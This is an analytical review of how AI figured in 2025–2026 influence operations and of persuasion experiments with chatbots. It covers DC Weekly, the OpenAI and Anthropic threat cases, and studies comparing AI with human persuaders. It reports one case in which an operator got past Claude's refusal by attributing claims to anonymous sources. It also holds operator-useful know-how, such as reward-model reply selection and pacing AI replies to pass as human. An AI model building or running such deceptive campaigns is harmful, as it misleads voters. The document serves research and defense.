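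Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still often matched an article another outlet had published the same day. One article from the first day of the change carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Because the date of the change was known, the researchers could compare the site's output before and after it.

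DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. Its output had slowed in the two months before, so the researchers used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They acknowledge that something else inside the operation could have changed at the same time.

AI more plausibly caused the increase by giving the operators more articles to work with than by speeding up writing, because rewriting an article takes longer than copying it. When they could only copy, they needed sources that already had the right slant. With AI they could translate Russian state media into English, or take an ordinary news report and add the hostility themselves. Automated scoring may also have saved them time in choosing articles.

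The range of subjects seems to have widened too. Wack and colleagues used software that groups words into topics, then measured how evenly each article was spread across 28 of them. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55%. This measures range only indirectly, because it shows how mixed each article is, and a site could cover many subjects with articles that each stick to one. In a separate test, the researchers found much more attention to guns and crime in October than in June. The change remained after they controlled for articles about Israel and Ukraine, so the outbreak of war in Gaza that October did not fully explain it.

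To test persuasiveness, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods clearly increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants rated the site about equally credible in both cases. With only ten articles from each period, the test could have missed a modest loss of quality. However, the older articles were written by people at established outlets, which made them a reasonably demanding standard for the AI versions.

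Wack and colleagues think these articles mostly served as a backdrop for a small number of carefully invented stories, so persuading readers may not have been the articles' main purpose. One such story, which members of the US Congress repeated, claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. AI made the backdrop larger and more varied, but the study doesn't show that it improved the invented stories.

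### The GPT-3 propaganda experiment

The survey at DC Weekly largely repeated the method of an older experiment. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared real propaganda with text from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Russia or Iran. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples. GPT-3 then wrote three versions of the article.

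Researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Each participant read articles on two of the subjects and, for comparison, gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything.

| What participants read | Share who agreed with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unedited | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, after removing two that missed the point | 45.6% |
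| GPT-3 articles written from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The most persuasive GPT-3 article on each subject, from better instructions | 52.7% |

A model that is now very old came within four percentage points of the human propagandists, and a little human help removed most of the gap. The last row is less informative than it looks because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to identify the most persuasive articles. An operator would have to guess in advance which articles would work or pay to test them.

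The human-written articles also set a low standard for comparison. Some contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of their readers found them trustworthy. The topics probably made persuasion easier as well. In *The Disinformation Machine*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, Goldstein warns that people may know little about foreign policy questions such as sanctions on Syria, and that AI-generated propaganda might have less effect on which candidate they vote for.

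Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to do at least as well, and the DC Weekly survey is consistent with that, although it also tested an early model. Newer models may be more persuasive, but not necessarily by much. Williams and colleagues cite a comparison of 24 language models in which the larger ones were only marginally more persuasive, and their advantage came from staying coherent and on topic. Once a model can do that reliably, there may be little room to make a single article more persuasive. Live conversation is different because the model can respond to each person's objections.

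### Whether readers can recognise AI text

Machine-written text would be less useful to an operator if readers could easily recognise it. Loth and colleagues collected 2,438 judgments from 504 participants on whether news fragments were written by a person or a machine and whether they were real or fake. Participants correctly identified AI-written text 58.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified fake news more often, 68.1% of the time. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

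The AI text came from seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 2. All of them were old by the time the paper appeared in August 2026, so the 58.4% figure may overstate how well people can recognize text from current models. The participants also knew that some of the text was machine-written, a warning that people scrolling through a feed don't get.

The same study offers exploratory evidence that readers do worse at this when they answer quickly or grow tired. Participants correctly identified a text's origin in 47.8% of answers given within 34 seconds and 56.4% of slower ones. Both figures are below the headline figure of 58.4%, so they presumably cover a different set of texts. Accuracy in recognising fake news fell from 71.2% in a participant's first ten judgments to 60.9% in the 21st to 30th. But the 504 participants averaged fewer than five judgments each, so only a small and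 probably unusual minority can have reached the 21st. The study did not adjust for differences between participants, and it describes the decline as a pattern that still needs a proper test.

Williams and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample and material closer to what an influence operation would use. They had 13 models write news articles, account profiles, social media posts and replies, and asked 2,340 people in Britain to tell these from human work. For nine of the models, participants judged the AI material to be human-written more than half the time. Llama 3 had the highest rate, at 62%, and material from Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro passed as human more often than the human-written material did. The models did worst on false voting information for particular parts of London, which suggests that local knowledge was still hard to imitate in 2024.

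In this study, the more often participants mistook a model's text for human writing, the more often they mistook human writing for AI text. This is partly a result of the study's design, because participants probably expected about half the items to be AI-generated. Even so, readers who learn to suspect AI everywhere may also come to doubt real people.

Readers in these experiments judged isolated texts. Williams and colleagues found that models whose outputs resembled one another tended to pass as human less often, so an investigator who can see a thousand posts from the same network has a better chance of recognizing them as AI-written than a reader who sees one.

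### Cheap slop and better video

Although AI can write well, much of what operators publish is poor. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy examined nine operations for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, and found that AI had helped operators produce more material, faster, but that quality stayed low. The material included garbled text, presenters whose lips did not match their words, and imitations of celebrities that sounded little like them. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload promoted a fake documentary that used AI to impersonate Tom Cruise. Most of the nine operations attracted little genuine engagement, although Shadow Play's channels recorded 120 million views.

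These cases may make operators look clumsier than they are, because bad lip movements and leftover instructions help investigators find an operation. Some examples are also old. The Chinese operation Spamouflage used its AI news presenters in 2023, and video tools have changed a lot since then.

More recent operators have used synthetic video and voice more ambitiously. The operation that Anthropic linked to the MEK created an AI-generated speaker for each article promoting the political plan of Maryam Rajavi, one of the group's leaders. The operators animated these speakers, gave them Persian voices and made them look like average Iranians, while hiding that they were artificial. An invented citizen can be more useful than an invented newsreader because the video appears to show public support. But Anthropic doesn't report whether viewers believed the speakers were real, and it could not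 confirm how much genuine engagement the network received.

The technology is probably no longer the main obstacle. Daepp and colleagues cite research in which most people could not distinguish AI-generated text, audio and images from real ones. Yet the 72 people they interviewed in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections reported relatively few deceptive deepfakes (realistic fabrications of real people or events). AI mainly helped people produce material in several languages and formats more quickly. Many of the Indian political consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage.

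Covert operators have less reputation to protect, so the Indian findings may not apply to influence operations. But these operators also publish plenty of material that isn't meant to pass for a real recording. Before Moldova's 2025 election, for example, the pro-Russian Operation Undercut spread AI-generated cartoons that portrayed President Maia Sandu and her party as corrupt. More realistic video would have done little to help these cartoons, which failed to reach a wide audience because few people outside the network shared them.

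## Getting the material in front of real audiences

An operator can reach an audience by posting through its own accounts, buying followers or advertisements, recruiting influencers, broadcasting through a state outlet, or getting articles into real newspapers. AI can produce material for all of these routes, but the operator usually has to find the audience some other way. Newspapers are a partial exception, because a well-written article may persuade an editor to publish it.

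Nimmo said much the same in 2024 about the operations OpenAI had disrupted by then. He said AI gave operators more volume and better translations but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). The 2026 threat reports describe enough operations to check that claim against several routes to an audience.

### What AI can supply for each route

Posting from its own accounts costs an operation almost nothing, but new accounts have few followers. AI can write the posts and help build software that makes the accounts like and repost one another. This raises engagement counts but adds no real readers, and neither do bought followers or artificial views.

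Paid advertisements do reach real people, because the platform delivers them. In OpenAI's clearest example, scammers very likely based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency, then paid to show them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, whom they reached through the platform's targeting tools. OpenAI thinks these advertisements were a key driver of engagement.

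Open election advertising also shows how little AI can reduce the cost of reaching an audience. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. That is an average of over $600,000 each. Most of the money presumably bought airtime, which costs the same whether or not a campaign uses AI to make the advertisement.

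An operator can pay or mislead influencers to reach followers who already listen to them. Anthropic notes that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to push a political line. A model can draft the brief and the posts, but it can't provide the influencer's following.

Some operators want only a small audience. In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operators had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE. They relied entirely on the speakers' access to the council to reach their audience. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached it.

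Chatbots are a newer way to reach real audiences. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

### "Fish Food"

The best evidence on accounts and followers comes from "Fish Food", OpenAI's name for a group of ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users wrote material for Rybar's own channels. They also produced batches of short English comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar.

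On one occasion a user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators later found six of them on six different X accounts and compared the results:

| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Followers of the account | Over 600,000 | 827 |

These six tweets come close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances vary one factor while the others stay the same. The same operator produced all six with the same model and prompt. If AI authorship determined how far a post spread, they should have spread about equally far. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship.

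Follower counts explain only part of the gap. The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got at least 2,600 times as many views. That is about one view for every four followers, compared with one for every 15 on the smaller account. X's recommendation system may favour accounts that are already popular, or the larger account's followers may be more active. Some of the views may also be artificial.

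The six tweets had different wording and were not randomly assigned to accounts, so an operator might well have given the best line to the biggest account. OpenAI also could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to the accounts, so it is unclear whether one team controlled all six.

A more basic limit is that the batch contains no tweets written by people, so we can't use it to measure uplift. It suggests that a popular account spreads AI text much further than an obscure one does, but we can't tell from it whether a tweet by the popular account's usual writer would have got the same 150,000 views or twice as many. Researchers could begin that comparison, because these accounts also seem to post material that didn't come from ChatGPT. They would need many posts from each account, matched for subject and time of day.

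Rybar appears to treat distribution as a service it can sell. One user had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients, including management of X and Telegram accounts, a network of amplifiers, and paid publication in French-language media. The user's most ambitious proposal for Africa had an annual budget of up to $600,000. The full amount would pay for five million posts at 12 cents each, the cost in the worked example of Musser's model when 75% of drafts are usable. But the user's plans also included recruiting local agents and staging large events, which AI doesn't make much cheaper. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals.

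### Articles in real newspapers

Two other operations in the same threat report failed on social media and did better with news sites. "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its users, in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably elsewhere, had ChatGPT write general news for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine outlets, translate articles about the case from Russian, and write approving comments underneath. Some accounts complained about *Rolling Stone* Argentina's coverage of Rudnev in replies to the magazine's posts about music.

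The Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts drew fewer than ten reactions. Most of the comments were on the operation's own articles, so the operators were largely replying to themselves. But some of the articles appeared on regional news sites in Argentina, so OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale.

"No Bell" followed a similar course in Africa. A user probably in Russia had ChatGPT write long articles that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One recommended Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The operation also ran Facebook pages. One, Kenya Watchtower, was previously called Farmtown5, which suggests that the operators bought it. The most popular page reached about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three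 newer ones had almost none.

African news websites, however, published many of the long articles under the name of Manuel Godsin, the scholar whose existence investigators could not confirm. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles and Godsin's portrait on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. It again rated the operation at the low end of Category Four.

An Iranian operation, which OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), did this on a larger scale. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their copy, and placed almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. A Persian-language report by Radio Farda puts the number of outlets at 12. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations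 at Clemson University, said the copy "read authentic to the point where it was being published by legitimate outlets".

This is the strongest evidence that AI can help with distribution. The Jerusalem Post reported that OpenAI credited AI with helping operators place content before wider audiences. An editor at a small site may need commentary and have little time to check who wrote it, and clean copy in good English removes one obvious reason to reject a submission.

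But Russian military intelligence placed articles by invented writers in 2016, without a language model. One or two competent freelancers could write a hundred stories for seven bylines in a few months. AI probably saved the Iranian operators the expense and risk of hiring outsiders. It may also have let them try more outlets, but nobody has published a count of the articles that editors rejected.

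It is also unclear how often editors judged the text on its merits. OpenAI could not establish how the Argentine sites came to publish the articles about Rudnev, and Rybar's list of services included paid publication, where the quality of the writing matters much less.

Another Russian operation got its credible material from people instead. It ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, which recruited local staff who apparently didn't know who employed them. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT for tasks such as forging supposedly leaked documents.

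### A radio station and four state newsrooms

The operation in the Central African Republic had an audience from the start because it used an existing radio station. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, which the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group had created and funded in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

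The user supplied the topic and the talking points, which typically supported the Central African government and Wagner and criticised France. Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts in the style of a local journalist. It refused one request to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

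The station broadcast the material every day, Telegram channels amplified it, and local news outlets carried it. The operators also offered places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime, which helped them get material onto the national broadcaster. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. The station existed before Claude, so the operation might have received the same rating with scripts written by hand.

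Four other accounts, which Anthropic did not rate, were used to supply Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the website of the state news agency RIA Novosti, and a network of other outlets then repeated them. Readers who saw the same story in several places could easily think it had been independently confirmed. The former editor also amplified invented claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's September 2025 election. The other three accounts were used to supply Sputnik's Spanish and African services and RT's newsroom.

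Anthropic says that the widest genuine reach among its influence cases came where state media distributed the material. This is plausible for a national radio station or a global television channel, but Anthropic gives few measurements to support it. Its only view count for a matched item from the Russian desks is about 2,000, for a Telegram post. It also confirmed that some of the copy went on air, but did not estimate how many people heard it. The claim is therefore based largely on the outlets' existing audiences.

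### Campaigns about data centres and tariffs

Operators at the other extreme have no established outlet. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, both probably in China.

The users in "Data Center Bandwagon" were probably staff of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips arguing that AI data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. One theme was prices in capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays for power plants to be available at peak demand. Accounts posing as Americans posted the material on X with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction, which few people are likely to browse.

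The group was more ambitious in its internal documents than in its posts. It discussed using Facebook's groups, recommendation system and advertising tools to build an audience over time, and testing different topics and formats. The operators also tried to reach an existing audience. Posing as Chinese immigrants, they had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer who lived in the United States to speak about American policy failures. OpenAI reports no sign that this worked.

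The "Tech and Tariffs" group produced cartoons and comments attacking American trade policy. Its instructions were to show President Trump in the cartoons and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Related X accounts falsely claimed that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. Many of them dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X suspended them. OpenAI rated this activity Category One. It gave the data-centre campaign no separate rating, but found that neither campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

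OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres and was itself a target, so it had reasons to draw attention to these campaigns. If anything, that makes its low estimate of their reach more credible. The campaigns' failure is weak evidence about American opinion on data centres, since the operators took up worries that people already had.

### Does the route or the AI use predict reach?

The table lists the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026, ordered by Breakout category. The comparison below leaves out the cases marked with a dash.

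| Operation | Reported by | Main AI use | Main route | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African radio | Anthropic | Scripts, briefings and posts | Existing radio station, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
| "Trolling Stone" | OpenAI | Articles, translations, comments | Regional news sites; new Facebook pages | 4, low end |
| "No Bell" | OpenAI | Long articles and posts | African news sites; Facebook pages | 4, low end |
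| "Fish Food" | OpenAI | Posts and batches of comments | X and Telegram accounts, many with large followings | 3, top end |
| Iranian institutions | Anthropic | Manuals, plans and posts | Sympathetic channels, partly paid | 3 |
| UAE officials | Anthropic | Reports, testimony, profiles of targets | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Anthropic | False stories in bulk | Video channels on several platforms | 3 |
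| Burke Institute | OpenAI | Promotional posts and comments | Its own accounts and Telegram channels | 3, low end |
| LKM | Anthropic | Articles in about 20 languages | Its own fake news sites and X accounts | 2 |
| Malaysian platform | Anthropic | Software, voter profiles, rewritten news | Fake X accounts and one fake news site | 2 |
| MEK-linked network | Anthropic | Impersonation, posts, synthetic speakers | The group's own broadcasters and social accounts | 2 |
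| Kenyan tweets | Anthropic | Tweets in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | OpenAI | Comments and cartoons | X accounts with few followers | 1 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | OpenAI | Comments and images | Fake X accounts | – |
| Russian state-media desks | Anthropic | Articles, translations, captions | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | – |
| Chinese police operation | OpenAI | Editing status reports | Thousands of accounts, many of them fake | – |
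| "Dark Clark" (Social Research Center) | OpenAI | Forged documents | Fake research organisation | – |
| "Bogus Bylines" | OpenAI | Invented reporters and articles | 12 online news outlets | – |

The ratings of these operations match how they distributed their material more closely than how they used AI. All three Category Four operations got material into news outlets that already had readers or listeners, and none of the operations that relied only on their own accounts and sites rose above Category Three. Operations at every level of the scale used AI to write text. The Kenyan operator and the "Fish Food" users both ordered batches of short posts, but the Kenyan operation rated Category One and "Fish Food" rated at the top of Category Three. LKM published thousands of articles and reached Category Two, while "No Bell" reached Category Four with a byline that appears on 53 articles.

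The MEK-linked network had television, satellite radio and shortwave radio, but Anthropic placed it in Category Two because it saw the material only on the group's own media and supporting accounts. Owning a broadcaster evidently doesn't earn a higher rating unless people outside the movement pick up the material.

The pattern is also partly circular, because an operation that places an article in a real newspaper gets a Category Four rating by definition, even if hardly anyone reads it. Ranking the operations by views might change the order. One "Fish Food" tweet had more than 150,000 views, while neither company reports how many people read the articles on Argentine and African news sites.

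The cases are also not a representative sample. Threat reports cover only operators who got caught and whose cases a company chose to publish. Every operator in the table used ChatGPT or Claude, so there are no operations without AI for comparison. Early takedowns lower the ratings of operators who were still building an audience, but have little effect on the ratings of those who already had a radio station. Operators with access to newspapers or broadcasters may also have more money and better staff, which could themselves increase reach.

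The table has only 13 rated cases, so it supports only modest conclusions. Making text with AI is clearly not enough to reach people, and an existing audience seems to help a great deal. Whether AI adds anything for operations that already have an audience has not been measured.

### Whether demand limits misinformation more than supply

Some misinformation researchers argue that demand and attention limit the reach of false material more than supply does. False stories were plentiful and cheap to produce long before language models, and people who wanted them could already find more than they had time to read. Everyone else mostly ignores them, and AI doesn't give people more time to read. On this view, if AI increased the number of false articles tenfold, most of the additional ones would go unread.

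The 2026 cases largely fit the argument. Anthropic found that most of the influence content it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement, and OpenAI found the same of the Chinese campaigns. But there are several objections to the argument.

False stories aren't plentiful everywhere. An English-speaking American can find ones to suit any taste, but someone who wants political news in a less widely used language may have few sources of any kind. AI-written stories might attract more attention in those languages, although the Bengali ones from Bangladesh apparently didn't spread beyond the accounts that posted them.

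Editors of small news sites also need something to publish every day, even if it's on a subject their readers haven't asked about, such as Angola's president. "Bogus Bylines" suggests that AI can meet this need, and the articles then reach people who already visit the sites.

A further reply treats distribution as a lottery. If each post has a small chance *q* of catching on, the chance that at least one of *n* posts does so is:

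chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each post has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an operator has about a 10% chance of at least one success with 100 posts and a 63% chance with 1,000, and is almost certain to get one with 10,000. An operator who needs only one success could therefore gain a lot from cheap content. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that every post has the same independent chance. The "Fish Food" batch suggests that the odds depend heavily on the account, so thousands of extra posts from accounts without followers may add very little, and LKM's output is a discouraging example for operators who rely on volume.

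The most serious challenge concerns what counts as success. Linvill and Patrick Warren, who co-direct Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and spreads them through influencers. They argue in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), that the campaign mainly tries to change what people talk about. Politicians may then respond to what they take to be public concerns, even if nobody has changed their mind.

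Researchers followed 11 stories that accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife of extravagant purchases. The stories contained unusual words, which made them easy to trace. For example, hardly anyone on X mentioned Zelenskyy and "Cartier" together before one of the stories appeared. The researchers counted all posts about Zelenskyy, and the share containing the new word, before and after each story's release. In the week after release, a story accounted for about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy on average.

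That is a large share for an invented story about a wartime president. But the researchers studied well-documented stories, and stories that fail to spread are less likely to be well documented, so the average for all of Storm-1516's inventions may be lower. The share also doesn't measure how many people saw the posts or how many of the posts mocked the claim.

The study weakens the view that influence operations can't capture attention, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible for this campaign's success. The campaign needed only 11 stories over about a year and a half, which a few people could have written by hand. It succeeded because the operators paid influencers and were good at finding communities that, in Linvill's account, wanted to believe the stories.

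### The US midterm elections of 2026

In September 2026, ahead of the US midterms on 3 November, a network spread apparently AI-generated videos on X and Bluesky in two waves within about a week. The videos made false or unsupported claims about Democratic Senate candidates, and some imitated reports by CNN, the BBC and *The New York Times*. Graphika attributed them to Operation Overload, the pro-Russian campaign that had earlier faked Tom Cruise's voice. However, American officials thought the Russian effort was less extensive and less coordinated than some previous ones, according to *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms*, a summary of *Times* reporting by the Ukrainian outlet NV.

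Assessments since the vote cover domestic rumours in more detail. *After the Vote*, a review by the social media monitoring company Open Measures, found that thousands of accounts promoted claims of election fraud on polling day, often by claiming that power cuts and machine faults were deliberate. The claims lost much of their force after Trump said he was willing to accept the results. When he later cast doubt on the voting machines himself, his posts excited some activists but did not catch on more widely.

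This supports the argument about demand, because interest faded even though rumours were plentiful and one of the most prominent people in the world was supplying some of them. But it is weak evidence about influence operations, because most of these accounts had openly promoted similar claims after earlier elections.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met in Washington a few days before the vote still had basic questions about how effective AI is in elections. A month after the vote, there appears to be no public estimate of how many real voters saw Operation Overload's videos. The closest is still the officials' judgement from September, which concerns the size of the Russian effort rather than its audience.

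## Persuading individuals in conversation

A conversation lets a persuader answer each person's doubts, but without AI, someone has to spend time on every target. In the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. At that length, 10,000 conversations would take more than 2,300 hours.

Cheap labour can do some of this work. At $6 an hour, the wage in Musser's worked cost example, a 14-minute conversation costs $1.40, and 10,000 cost $14,000. Skilled persuaders are much more expensive: professional canvassers in the same comparison were paid £140 an hour, or about £33 a conversation. An operator would also need people who speak the target's language. A language model can argue in many languages with thousands of people at once, so this may be the stage where AI gives operators something most of them could not have bought before.

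### Conversations compared with written messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on what makes a chatbot persuasive. Its 76,977 participants, all British adults, rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to increase their agreement, and rated the statement again. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

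Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 instead of talking with it. The message moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation moved people about 10.5 points, 3.6 more than the message. When the researchers surveyed people again a month after conversations with an earlier model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's morals did less or backfired. Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points.

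A cheaper improvement came from a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could do the same without any AI company noticing, but would first need thousands of conversations and a measure of how far each one shifted opinions. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the experiments, has a policy against sharing such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

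More persuasive models were also less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but when a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if somebody combined all the most persuasive settings:

| | Average across the experiments | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
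| Effect on those who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, thinks that a chatbot asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. Inaccuracy would be a problem for an honest campaign, but a covert operator may not care unless the target checks the claims.

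### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions about a policy may be easier to move than opinions about a presidential candidate. About two months before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, in *Nature*). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her when it focused on policy. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

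Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The largest shift came among about 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Americans had heard much more about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics, which may explain part of the difference between the ballot measure and the presidential race, but not why Canadians and Poles moved so much further than Americans in national elections.

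*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect in the American study remained after a month. Here, too, much of the persuasion came from facts, and chatbots that could not use them were far less effective. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

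The comparison with advertisements relied on other researchers' experiments, which had different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots and advertisements in the same survey. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition was 20 percentage points higher among Americans who talked with a chatbot arguing for the policy than among those who watched an unrelated video. A real 30- to 60-second advocacy video raised support by 13.5 points, about two-thirds of the chatbot's effect. The typical chatbot conversation took seven turns, so a campaign that can hold people's attention only briefly may still do better with the video.

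Chen and colleagues tested seven models on a total of 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. They also found that telling GPT-4.1 to argue from facts reduced its effect from 17 points to 13, an exception to the rule that such instructions make chatbots more persuasive. An operator who copied the best instructions from one experiment could therefore end up with a less persuasive chatbot.

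### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

For a well-funded operator, the best alternative to AI is a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with five groups of human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
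|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

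None of the debaters, canvassers or other human persuaders reliably did better than the AI, even though the best performers could win £1,000. The AI also had a larger effect on donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

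The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This slower version is a better guide to covert operations, because an operator posing as an ordinary person would arouse suspicion by answering every message with 300 words in under a second. Participants also found the slower AI more human. It still did as well as coached champions and about twice as well as ordinary people, though the ordinary people took part in a different round of the study. So an operator who replaced ordinary staff with AI could get much better results and save on wages.

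The comparison may overstate that gain. The platform disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so people had to compose every message from scratch. A troll farm could give its staff a file of prepared answers and have each person run several chats at once. Experienced salespeople or politicians might also do better than debaters.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. An operator who wants to influence an election would therefore need to talk to people shortly before it, or repeatedly.

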